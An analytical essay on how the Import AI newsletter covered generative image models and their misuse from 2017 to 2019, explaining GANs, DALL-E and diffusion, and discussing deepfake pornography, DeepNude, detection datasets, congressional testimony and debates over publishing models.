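# Import AI on generative image models and their misuse, 2018–2023

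## The newsletter, its author and how image generators work

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, then a technology journalist, sent out the first issue on 1 August 2016 and was still publishing it in 2026, when *Import AI 467* came out. Those ten years cover most of the history of convincing machine-made images. When the newsletter began, few people outside research were interested in image generators. By the end of 2022, anyone with a decent home graphics card could make a picture by typing a sentence. Clark wrote about these systems as they appeared and often guessed how people would use or abuse them. Because the issues are dated, readers can check his guesses against what happened.

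### How an issue is built

The first issue of *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) was little more than a list of links, with fewer than ten items, most of them only a few sentences long. It opened with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the dominant image generators of the next few years. Clark remarked that they were "quite unstable" and that choosing their settings was mostly intuition. The issue closed with a Twitter account on which Tom White used AI to alter faces. Clark thought it had made Benjamin Franklin look happier, though perhaps not Barack Obama. In the fourth issue, a few weeks later, he told readers not to believe what they saw, because new ways of altering images and video would lead to "new forms of propaganda, art and, of course, memes."

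By the autumn of 2018, issues had become longer and more regular. Clark's *Import AI 114* (2018) is a fair sample. Most items summarise a research paper or a policy document, covering what the researchers built, how they tested it, what results they got and where to read the original. Clark then gives his own view in a paragraph headed "Why it matters". One item covers HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions that a system can answer only by combining several documents. Clark predicts that larger datasets of this kind will advance language systems, and adds that machines might beat people at this one fairly soon.

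News from OpenAI, Clark's employer at the time, has its own heading. The issue ends with "Tech Tales", a short science-fiction story by Clark. That week's story is about drones that nag old people to take walks and eat better salads. The stories borrow from the research, but it would be unfair to score them as forecasts.

Some 2018 and 2019 issues of Import AI contain a section by another writer, called "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe". GovAI's staff page *Matthew van der Merwe* lists him as a research fellow at that AI governance organisation who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a note above the section, Clark explains that he edits it lightly and adds, "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me". Van der Merwe's items have "Why it matters" paragraphs, as Clark's do, so it is easy to mistake his opinions for Clark's. For instance, van der Merwe wrote the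 one in issue 114 on Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Clark's *Import AI 132* (2019) has the same note, and also a guest post on automation and jobs from the website Skynet Today.

### Clark's jobs and interests

On his author page, Clark describes the newsletter as an attempt to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to more people. Its reported readership grew from more than 10,000 in 2018 (Clark's witness biography for the US House of Representatives) to more than 25,000 in 2022 (the OECD's speaker page *Jack Clark*) and 70,000 by early 2026 (the Import AI website). These are presumably all his own counts.

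He came to the subject as a reporter, at The Register and then at Bloomberg. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) said he had worked as a technology journalist for around eight years. In the autumn of 2016 he joined OpenAI as strategy and communications director, a job he described as explaining AI to the world, and said he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director, and in that role testified to the House intelligence committee in June 2019 about deepfakes, which are images, video or recordings altered or made with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not.

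Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020. *January 2021 News* (2021), a link digest from Gwern.net, lists him among the departures, next to Dario Amodei. He later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others.

The work of both employers bears on what Clark has written about image models. OpenAI made DALL-E, a text-to-image model announced in January 2021, and much of that work must have happened while Clark was on the staff. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Clark therefore has a stake in whether developers should publish their models, because his own company has chosen not to, though his views may well be right.

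### How a GAN is trained

Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, illustrates a problem that GANs avoid. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next frame in a video of a turning head, and is penalised for the average squared difference between its pixels and the true ones. The head might turn a little more or a little less, so several next frames are possible. The network gets the lowest expected penalty by predicting an average of them all, which is blurry. In Goodfellow's illustration, the ears practically vanish.

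A GAN replaces the fixed penalty with a second network. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Clark (2017) used nearly the same comparison in *Import AI*, with a forger and someone whose job is to catch forgers.

The first network, the generator, turns a latent code, which is a list of random numbers, into an image. The second, the discriminator, takes an image and returns its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them. The program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that its output rises for the real images and falls for the fakes. Then it draws new latent codes and, keeping the discriminator fixed, adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator's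 output for the fakes rises. It repeats these two steps for many thousands of rounds. The generator never receives a real image and learns only through the discriminator, a point that the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) singles out as crucial.

In symbols, the two networks play this game:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real image, *z* a latent code, *G(z)* the image the generator makes from it, and *D* the discriminator's output. The sum is largest when *D* is 1 for every real image and 0 for every fake, so training the discriminator raises the sum and training the generator lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has a single solution, at which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image.

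The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and real training is less reliable. Early on, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the formula then gives the generator almost no signal about how to improve. The 2014 team fixed this by having the generator maximise log *D(G(z))* instead. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it can also start turning many different codes into the same image, which the team called "the Helvetica scenario". Clark had mentioned this sort of instability in his first issue.

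After training, the generator works alone and makes a whole image in one quick pass. Nearby codes give similar images, so the 2014 team could turn a handwritten 1 gradually into a 5 by moving from one code to another. BigGAN and StyleGAN, the 2018 systems that made such images convincing, are refinements of the same scheme.

The scheme also complicates efforts to detect fakes automatically. It trains a generator to fool a detector, so a better detector can help produce a better generator, as Clark told Congress.

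### How DALL-E builds a picture from a sentence

A basic GAN gives users no way to request a particular picture. Researchers had used GANs to make images from captions since 2016, mostly with small datasets, but the results often had distorted or illogically placed objects. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* explained at DALL-E's launch that the model instead works somewhat like GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, which continues a passage by predicting what comes next.

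That method is poorly suited to pixels because there are too many of them. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained a separate network to compress each image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. That leaves 1,024 tokens to predict. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels, with some loss. The texture of a cat's fur or the lettering on a shop front may smear, but the cat or shop is still recognisable.

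Next they combined each caption and its image into one sequence, with up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each token from those before it. The transformer had 12 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 250 million image-text pairs from the internet.

To make a new picture, the user supplies only the caption. The transformer computes a probability for each of the 8,192 codes in the first square of the grid, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that code to the sequence and repeats the process for the second square, with the transformer now using both the caption and the first code. After 1,024 rounds the grid is full and the decoder turns it into an image. Because the draws are random, the same caption gives a different picture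 each time.

Many of those pictures are poor, so OpenAI generated 512 for each caption and ranked them with CLIP, another of its models, which scores how well an image fits a text. Generating all 512 takes more than half a million token predictions, and those within each picture must run one after another. Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP* reports that the interactive viewer displayed only the best 32. The results were good for their time. In a best-of-five vote, people judged DALL-E's image more realistic than one from an earlier system, DF-GAN, in 90% of cases, and a better match to the caption in 93.3%, though each DALL-E image had been selected from 512.

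### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Diffusion models became prominent soon afterwards. *Image Generation Models*, a technical survey by Shirvani (2026), describes them as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models. Latent diffusion, presented in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), is the most important version for this report because Stable Diffusion is built on it.

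Training starts with ruining pictures. The researchers take an image, mix in a random amount of noise, and train a network to estimate the noise that they added. They know the right answer, since they added it themselves, so there is no need for a second network to act as judge during this training. For latent diffusion the quantity to minimise is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

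The first *ε* is the true noise, and *ε*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's estimate of it. The network makes that estimate from the noisy image *z*<sub>t</sub>, the step number *t* (which indicates how noisy the image is) and an encoded version of the caption *y*.

A network that can estimate noise can also make images. The program fills a grid with random numbers, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats. Rombach and colleagues used 200 steps for their sample pictures. Broad shapes tend to emerge first and details later.

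Two additions reduce the computing this process needs and make it steerable. Compression reduces the computing. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers and expands it again. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only on the small grid. In their text-to-image model, the grid measured 32 by 32 for a 256-pixel image, the same size as DALL-E's, and the autoencoder's decoder expanded it into pixels once, at the end.

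The caption steers the denoising. A transformer turns its words into lists of numbers, and at every denoising step a mechanism called cross-attention computes how relevant each part of the caption is to each position in the grid, and mixes that information in. With a technique called guidance, the network also estimates the noise twice, with the caption and without it, and then exaggerates the difference. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, guidance improved the model's score from 23.31 to 12.63, close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, a diffusion model with four times as many parameters.

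Latent diffusion is still slower than a GAN, which needs a single pass. But the latent diffusion model was small enough for more people to run. Its 1.45 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. DALL-E's 12 billion parameters, also at two bytes each, took up about 24 gigabytes. That was too much for the 16-gigabyte processors on which OpenAI trained it, so its engineers had to split the model across several.

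### What a user can do with the weights

A developer can offer controlled access to a finished model, which means people can use it only through the developer's service. The user sends a prompt to the developer's computers and receives a picture. The developer can refuse a prompt that names a real person, check the picture before sending it, keep a record of requests, close an account, or withdraw the model. Its filters sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through, but users cannot switch them off.

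With an open release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine, where nobody else sees the prompts. A safety filter may come with the download, but the user can delete it. The user can also train the model further, for example on photographs of one person or on a kind of image the developer left out on purpose, and share the altered copy. If the developer later regrets the release, it can take down its own download page but cannot remove the copies other people already have.

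The same freedoms have many harmless uses. Researchers can examine a model's internals, and artists can work without paying a fee or sending private pictures to a company. People also find uses that the maker never offered. OpenAI released the smallest version of CLIP in January 2021, and by the end of that month, according to *January 2021 News*, people were using it to steer image generators such as BigGAN towards a written description.

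Rombach and colleagues put their trained models online. They wrote that cheaper image generation opens the technology to more people but also makes manipulated images easier to create and spread. They also noted that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

Adapting a released model takes far less computing than building one. In *Import AI 132*, Clark described how researchers in Korea had turned BERT, a language model released by Google, into a specialist in biomedical text. The extra training took more than 20 days on eight processors, but fitting the result to a particular task could take as little as an hour on one. Clark expected this pattern to recur often in 2019 and beyond. At the time, it bothered him that researchers were coming to depend on the computing budgets of private companies, but he did not mention misuse.

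## 2017–2018: fake photographs become convincing

In October 2017 most GAN pictures were still small, and large ones tended to be warped. Issue 66 of Import AI, published that month, opened with a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose fake portraits measured 1,024 pixels on each side. Clark announced "a Fake News future" in his headline. He thought some of the portraits looked indistinguishable from real photographs at first glance, though he noted that the examples were cherry-picked.

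### Growing a network in stages

Large images are hard for a GAN to produce because they contain more details that the generator can get wrong. When an image has more than a million pixels, the discriminator easily becomes so confident that its feedback no longer helps the generator improve.

In NVIDIA's method, progressive growing, the researchers shrink the training photographs to 4 by 4 pixels and train a small generator and a small discriminator on them. A face at that size is just a smudge on a background, so both networks learn it quickly. The researchers then add layers to each network, double the resolution, and train again, repeating this until they reach 1,024 by 1,024 pixels after eight doublings.

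The new layers start out with random weights and would spoil the picture if they took over at once. The researchers therefore fade them in:

$$\text{image} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old image, enlarged} + \alpha\cdot\text{new layers' image}$$

During training, *α* rises gradually from 0 to 1. The older layers keep learning throughout, but by the time the network is learning to draw eyelashes, it has mostly learned where the eyes go. Clark quoted the paper's evidence for this, a comparison of real and generated images at several scales in which the match levelled off first for the coarsest structure, then for each finer scale in turn.

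For the faces, NVIDIA assembled CelebA-HQ, a dataset of 30,000 celebrity pictures, and trained for 20 days on one Tesla P100 processor. Clark called GAN training "incredibly expensive" on this evidence. That was true for a student renting the processor by the hour, but a government or a well-funded propaganda group could easily have paid for the 480 hours.

### The fake-news forecast

Clark was "certain" that bad actors would use GANs to make images for fake news, but thought it only "possible" that a new era of "visceral" fake news would follow. He wrote that it was fairly difficult at the time to make a picture of a world leader in a compromising situation, or to produce cheap images of a government's, charity's or company's buildings on fire. He expected larger datasets and better training methods to make this easier, perhaps along with CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds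 of image, such as aerial photographs and maps.

He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to disprove. But his examples were specific, and the one about a burning building nearly came true in 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online.

Despite its picture quality, NVIDIA's system was far from able to produce those examples. A generator trained on celebrity portraits produces random people who do not exist. The user could not ask for a particular president, and the network was not trained on images of ministries or fires, so Photoshop was still more useful for propaganda in 2017.

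### Deepfakes arrive from another direction

The first wave of abuse began within weeks and was mostly pornography rather than fake news. The Week reported that in December 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" started posting realistic fake videos of celebrities having sex. By January the technique was available in a free program, FakeApp, which people eventually downloaded more than 120,000 times. Swapping a face into an existing video avoids the problem that held back NVIDIA's generator, because the software has to fake only the face and the real footage supplies the body, the room and the movement.

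Clark seems to have passed over deepfakes at first. Issues 73 to 83, which ran from December 2017 to the end of February 2018, do not mention them. The closest he came was in *Import AI #82*, where he described a collection of 2.9 million anime images, 8.7% of them rated explicit, and worried that it would lead to "various grubby AI experiments", though he hoped he would be proved wrong.

Clark paid more attention to faked voices. In issue 74 he covered Tacotron 2, Google's speech generator. Listeners rated its speech 4.53, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings. He predicted that the next step would be to retrain such a system to imitate a chosen speaker from a small amount of data. About two months later he covered a Baidu system that did this badly. Clark thought even the best versions, which needed a hundred samples of a voice, sounded like a troll at the bottom of a well. He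 expected real problems only after further increases in computing power.

The Baidu item appeared just below an announcement of a long report on AI misuse that Clark had helped write. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed potential security threats from malicious uses of AI and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit them. Its 26 authors also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with Clark.

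Clark (2018) introduced the report in *Import AI #83* by calling AI an "omni-use" technology, meaning that it has too many uses to sort into civilian and military. He thought regulating it to stop bad actors was mostly hopeless, and wanted researchers to develop new norms and standards for sharing information instead. Researchers were publishing nearly everything, which he considered "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future", once computers and algorithms had improved a little more.

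That is a bigger claim than anything in the fake-news forecast, and it is in tension with what Clark had written four months earlier. In issue 66, a few items below the NVIDIA faces, he welcomed the growing practice of releasing trained models because it helped developers who lacked computing power, and he told readers to get some. The two views are compatible if only later, stronger models were dangerous, but he did not say how anyone would recognise when openness stopped being acceptable.

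### BigGAN: the same recipe, scaled up

NVIDIA's portraits were convincing partly because faces are so alike. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from dogs to lorries, is much harder to imitate. A paper released at the end of September 2018 described BigGAN, a system that imitated ImageNet far better than any before it. The paper was under anonymous review for a conference, so Clark declined to guess who had written it. It turned out to be by Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan, and came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

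In issue 114, Clark reported that the models had two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and trained on batches eight times as large. A larger batch includes more of the 1,000 categories in each weight update, which gives both networks a steadier signal. The largest images were 512 by 512 pixels. Scaling up also made training unstable. The researchers found ways to reduce the instability, but they couldn't eliminate it without losing much of the image quality.

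The paper scored its images in two ways, both of which rely on Inception, a network trained to recognise objects. The Inception Score is high when the network confidently assigns each picture to a category and the pictures as a whole cover many categories. The other measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. As Google Research's *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* (2019) explains, it takes many real and many generated images, uses Inception to reduce each one to a list of numbers describing its important features, and calculates how far apart the two groups lie:

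$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average of a group's features and *Σ* describes how they vary together, with *r* for real images and *g* for generated ones. A generator that produces the same perfect picture of a dog every time scores badly, because its images vary too little.

In the first public version of the BigGAN paper, from September 2018, the model had an Inception Score of 166.3 and an FID of 9.6 on 128-pixel images. The previous bests were 52.52 and 18.65. In the final version, published in 2019, the scores were 166.5 and 7.4.

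### What the truncation trick does

BigGAN's users could also trade variety for quality, using what the paper calls the truncation trick. During training, the numbers in the latent code come from a bell curve centred on zero, so most are small and a few are large. After training, the user sets a threshold, and the program redraws any number further from zero than that. The generator then receives only the kind of values that were most common in training, which makes its pictures look better but also more alike. With a threshold close to zero, every picture in a category is nearly the same. The Inception Score keeps rising as the threshold falls, since it does not penalise sameness within a category. The FID improves at first and then gets much worse.

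Clark explained this incorrectly. He quoted the paper's phrase about a trade-off between "sample variety and fidelity", but told readers they could adjust what the system depicts by choosing which images to prioritise in training. Someone who wanted a field with a pond would favour photographs containing ponds, and would pick ponds of different sizes to vary the pond's size. He thought this "semantic dial" would be useful for making faked images to a specification.

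Turning down the real dial gives the user more typical ponds but no control over their size. It involves no choice of training images and no retraining. BigGAN's users had some control because they could choose among the 1,000 categories, but a hoaxer usually needs a particular place or person. So Clark's mistake made the system sound more useful for deception than it was.

Clark also covered research aimed directly at controlling what GANs produce. In a system he described in issue 79, a GAN shows the user a set of pictures, the user picks favourites, and the program combines and mutates their latent codes to make the next set. People who used it to try to recreate a given picture rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Clark attributed the gap to shoes being simpler and people being very good at noticing flaws in faces. In issue 123, late in 2018, he described GANpaint,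 an MIT website built on the discovery that individual units inside a GAN correspond to things such as sky. When a visitor brushes over part of a picture to add sky, the program activates the corresponding unit to paint it there.

Clark gives misuse only a few lines in the BigGAN item, writing that a patient and determined person with the right data could now make photorealistic fakes. His "Why it matters" paragraph is instead about how simple the approach was. The researchers had taken existing techniques, made everything bigger and fixed what broke, much as DeepMind and OpenAI had recently done with systems that learn by trial and error. This was probably the more useful observation, because DALL-E came out of the same approach.

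### A measure for fake video

Fake video was the obvious next worry. In June 2018, the headline of Clark's *Import AI #97* included the phrase "Faking Obama and Putin". The same year, according to The Week, BuzzFeed made a deepfake of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, to warn the public about the technology. But nobody had a good way to measure how fast video generators were improving. Older metrics scored each frame separately, so a clip with sharp frames could score well even if the person in it jumped from place to place between frames.

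*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) proposed the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). It works like the FID, except that its feature-extracting network processes whole clips. The network was trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, so its features reflect movement as well as appearance. FVD matched people's rankings of generated videos better than the alternatives did. The researchers also released clips from the strategy game StarCraft 2, 14,000 for each of four scenarios, as a step between toy examples and real footage.

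Clark made this the headline item of issue 124, in December 2018. He expected synthetic video to have immediate uses in automated propaganda. He argued that an agreed measure would let people follow progress and estimate when fake video would become good enough to worry those outside AI research, which might give policymakers some warning.

FVD became the most popular measure of its kind, but it could provide only part of that warning. It compares large collections of clips, while a hoaxer needs only one good clip and can discard the failures. Nobody knew what score corresponded to a video that would fool a viewer, so a falling FVD could show that generators were improving, and perhaps how quickly, but not when they would reach the threshold Clark cared about.

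Earlier in the item, Clark observed that AI fields tend to advance faster once researchers settle on a shared measure, perhaps because busy people can use it to judge which papers are worth reading. If so, the measure for fake video would also help to bring fake video about, a tension Clark did not remark on.

### StyleGAN and the missing paragraph

A week later, NVIDIA was in the headline again. *Import AI 125* covered StyleGAN, which used a new generator design to produce images of faces. Clark judged from these faces that neural networks could now produce still images good enough to fool most people, but he cited no test in which people had tried to spot the fakes.

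An ordinary generator takes in the latent code at the first layer and builds everything from it. StyleGAN's generator starts from the same small block of learned numbers every time. A separate network turns the latent code into "styles", and these adjust the image at every layer:

$$\text{output}_i = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is one of the layer's feature maps, a grid showing where some visual feature appears. The formula first resets the map to a standard average and spread, then multiplies it by *y*<sub>s</sub> and adds *y*<sub>b</sub>, both of which come from the style. Because of the reset, each style mostly affects its own layer before the next style replaces it.

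The early layers work at low resolution, so their styles control coarse traits such as the pose and the shape of the face. Middle layers affect the features and hairstyle, and late layers affect the colouring. A user can therefore combine the styles of two people's faces. Dynamically Typed's *#4* reproduced a grid from the paper in which faces take their coarse, middle or fine styles from someone else. This gave users the kind of control over content that Clark had wrongly credited to BigGAN, although the model still could not produce a named person on request.

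NVIDIA also added random noise at each layer. A face has many details whose exact arrangement does not matter, such as where each hair falls. The noise lets the generator place these details at random instead of deriving them from the latent code, which it can then use for the features that distinguish one person from another. Changing only the noise gives the same person with slightly different hair.

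Clark was impressed by how quickly generated images had improved. He recalled that the original GAN paper, about four years earlier, had offered smeared black-and-white faces. He welcomed the new paper's brief discussion of bias in training images, but called it "a missed opportunity" that the paper didn't discuss the policy implications of a system that makes customisable fake faces.

Clark had been sharper with Facebook at the start of the year. In issue 80 he covered DensePose, which maps people's bodies in photographs and video in three dimensions. He feared it would help governments monitor crowds. The paper did not mention surveillance, and he asked whether Facebook had even considered it. He added that the field, including OpenAI, needed to deal more publicly with the dangers of what it released.

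By then, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had proposed making such discussion compulsory. Clark reported in issue 90, that spring, that the group wanted peer reviewers to require papers on generative models to discuss possible harm to privacy and democratic debate. The group also wanted funders to turn down research likely to do more harm than good. Clark called the funding proposal "acutely dangerous" because he thought forbidding research would probably cause more problems than it solved.

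If reviewers had adopted the milder rule, NVIDIA's researchers would have had to write the paragraph Clark found missing. It is doubtful that this would have achieved much. The researchers knew better than anyone what their generator could do, but they were graphics specialists with no particular knowledge of propaganda, and a required paragraph easily becomes a formality. The rule also would not have kept anyone from getting the system. NVIDIA was planning to release the code, some trained networks and the new face dataset, and StyleGAN faces later turned up on fake social-media profiles. Clark did not object to the release, and he ended the item by telling readers where to get the files.

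## 2019–2020: deepfakes in use and the argument over publication

In 2017 and 2018 Clark had mostly guessed at how people would misuse image generators, but during 2019 he increasingly had real cases to report. "We're soon going to lose all trust in digital images and video", he wrote that February in issue 132, introducing an attempt to counter this.

### Training a detector

Researchers at two German universities and one in Italy had released FaceForensics, a collection of forged videos for training detectors. They took 1,000 YouTube clips from news, interviews and video blogs, and used three different programs to alter the face in each. Every real clip therefore has three forged versions with the same room, clothes and lighting, so a detector has to learn the marks that the programs leave on a face. If the clips were unmatched, it might learn only that fakes tend to show celebrities.

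A detector learns from single frames labelled real or forged, much as a GAN's discriminator does, but with no generator being trained against it. The researchers compared five detectors. XceptionNet, a general image-recognition network, did best when they also used "domain-specific information", which meant finding the face first and giving the network only that part of the frame.

The researchers also tested 143 people, who could tell real from forged 71% of the time in high-quality footage and 61% in low-quality footage. Guessing would score about 50%. Clark thought it was an open question whether fake imagery would be "defense dominant" or "offense dominant", meaning whether people spotting fakes or making them would have the advantage.

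The dataset could not settle that, because detectors trained on it learned to recognise three known programs. David Doermann, who had run the media forensics programme MediFor at DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a similar point to Congress that June. He said reliable detectors existed for particular deepfake programs, but only because the fakes' makers had concentrated on fooling the eye and not tried to hide other traces. He expected detectors to become less effective.

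### Clark's evidence to Congress

Doermann spoke at the hearing on 13 June 2019, where Clark also gave evidence. The transcript is the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, was worried mainly about the 2020 election. He imagined a foreign state faking a video of a candidate accepting a bribe, and he urged social media companies to act before the election.

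Clark's written evidence focused on how easy the tools were to get. While preparing it, he and his colleagues found free online notebooks for training deepfake systems in a web browser, many more tools on GitHub, and several paid services. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to develop such a system. He thought people would have to distrust digital media unless something showed it was authentic.

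He suggested that platforms could confirm that a picture came straight from a phone's camera, and that editing software could keep a log of changes. He also wanted the government to measure how good fakes and detectors were, since nobody knew. On publication, he described OpenAI's attempt to release GPT-2, a text generator, in stages. OpenAI had released a small version in February and a medium one in May, and was exploring ways to share larger ones privately with partners who would study misuse. He admitted that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat, or how to weigh that threat against the benefits of release.

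The law professor Danielle Citron raised the subject of pornography, which neither Clark's written evidence nor his opening statement mentions. She told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose enemies had spread a deepfake sex video of her in 2018, along with her home address and rape threats. Ayyub could not work for a time and stayed off online platforms for several months.

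### DeepNude

Ten days after the hearing, a website began offering a program called DeepNude. A user gave it a photograph of a clothed woman, and about 30 seconds later it produced a version in which she appeared naked. The program replaced the clothes with a fake body, generated from what it had learned from pictures of other women. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on women.

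*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace, describes the sale and withdrawal of the app DeepNude. The free version put a large watermark on each picture, while a $50 licence reduced this to a small mark reading "fake". On 27 June the journalist Samantha Cole criticised the app in Motherboard, and so many people then tried to download it that the website went down within a day. The makers, who counted 95,464 active users that month, declared that "the world is not ready for DeepNude" and withdrew the app.

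A couple of days later, the creator changed course and published the app's code on GitHub, arguing that others had already copied the app so widely that keeping the original private served no purpose. Clark reported this in *Import AI 154* in July.

This is a weak excuse, since the copies existed only because the makers had offered the program to the public. Source code is also more useful than a copy of an app, because a programmer can read, fix and improve it. Ajder and colleagues found two new websites selling access to what they advertised as an improved DeepNude, for as little as $1 a photo. It is unclear whether either used the published code. The original makers sold the business to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

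### Clark's argument about publication norms

Clark thought DeepNude illustrated a wider problem. He said AI systems had become powerful and versatile, and were fairly easy to build "once you have some pre-trained networks lying around". Publication norms meant that such networks were always available, he added. He renewed his 2018 call for new norms, warning that if researchers weren't careful, they could enable more things like DeepNude.

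Clark was probably right that open research had made the app easier to build, but pre-trained networks seem to have mattered less than published methods. According to Deeptrace, DeepNude was an image-translation system that its makers had trained for this purpose. CycleGAN, which Clark had mentioned in his 2017 fake-news forecast, belongs to the same broad family. If Deeptrace was right, the makers mainly took a published method from researchers, so a norm against releasing weights would not have stopped them. Keeping such methods unpublished might have, but it would also have kept a general technique from everyone who used it for maps or medical scans.

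Clark did not say in issue 154 which norm he wanted. The staged release he had described to Congress suits a large model that few others can afford to reproduce, but it would do little about a small program that an individual can train on a home computer.

There are also good reasons to publish, and Clark accepted some of them. "Science runs on openness", he told the committee. Researchers who describe a new generator may show only its best pictures, and others can check the claims properly only if they can run it. Closed models would have increased big companies' advantage over academics, which already worried Clark. Before the hearing, he had asked AI researchers and others for their views, and a common theme in the 25 replies was that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive because it has so many good uses.

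Openness also helps people trying to detect forgeries. The FaceForensics team could forge 3,000 clips because forgery programs were available to them. One of these, Deepfakes, grew out of code that a Reddit user of the same name wrote to make pornography.

At the hearing, Representative Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source. Doermann said they should, because adversaries would learn the techniques anyway and ordinary people needed tools to judge what they saw. But his example was MediFor, a programme for detecting fakes, and publishing a detector gives potential victims some protection even if forgers study it too. DeepNude's creator also argued that people already had the technology, but the app had almost no honest use. That argument therefore can't settle whether to publish without also considering how much easier a release makes the abuse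 and who else benefits.

Clark ended issue 154 with a fictional story in which cameras sign every photograph and tie it to its owner, much as in the verification schemes he had suggested to Congress three weeks earlier. The internet becomes quieter and people more guarded. Teenagers escape by sending each other generated videos and sexual avatars, which intelligence agencies then start to study. The story suggests that Clark had doubts about his own proposal.

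### What Deeptrace counted

In September 2019 Deeptrace published its report, quoting Clark's prediction that deepfakes would get "better, cheaper, and easier to make". The company found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% of them were pornographic. Dedicated deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of the videos, and mainstream pornography sites hosted another 802. The remaining videos, about 620, included comedy and political satire.

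Ajder and colleagues collected the data in June and July 2019. They found the dedicated sites through Google searches and links on deepfake forums, and searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube, the same search mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they instead counted the videos from channels devoted to making deepfakes.

With this method, Deeptrace could find only fakes that were labelled as fakes. Someone who forges a politician's confession will not label it "deepfake" or post it on a deepfake channel. The researchers also could not count clips shared on private messaging services, as Ayyub's was, and their sources were all on the English-speaking internet. Two of the pornography sites may also have included videos made without AI. The 96% is therefore the pornographic share of openly labelled deepfakes, and it does not rule out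 hidden political ones. Deeptrace also sold detection technology, so it had a commercial interest in alarming people, though that would hardly explain why it found so few political fakes.

The researchers' figures for victims would have left out many private individuals, who were the most likely targets of an app like DeepNude. All the people in the pornographic videos on the five largest sites were women, and 99% worked in entertainment. But the researchers took names from video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, which mostly covers well-known people. The count also left out DeepNude's output, because the app made still pictures.

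The political cases in the report do not support Schiff's fears very well. In Gabon, opponents of the government said that a New Year's video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill, was a deepfake. Soldiers who attempted a coup a week later mentioned his odd appearance in it. In Malaysia, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. The American example that most bothered the committee, a clip in which Nancy Pelosi seemed drunk, was real footage that someone had slowed down.

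Citron and her colleague Bobby Chesney called part of this problem the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Clark had accurately cited Gabon in his written evidence as a case of growing suspicion. His warnings about political manipulation were reasonable, but he had told Congress nothing about the women in those 14,000 videos, who were already being harmed.

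### Free faces and teenage deepfakes

In *Import AI 165*, also from September 2019, Clark covered a website that was giving away 100,000 StyleGAN-generated portraits of people who did not exist. He wrote that the site's creators had spent two years taking more than 29,000 photographs of 69 models to train StyleGAN. The creators said the models had agreed to this use, which Clark called encouraging and unusual.

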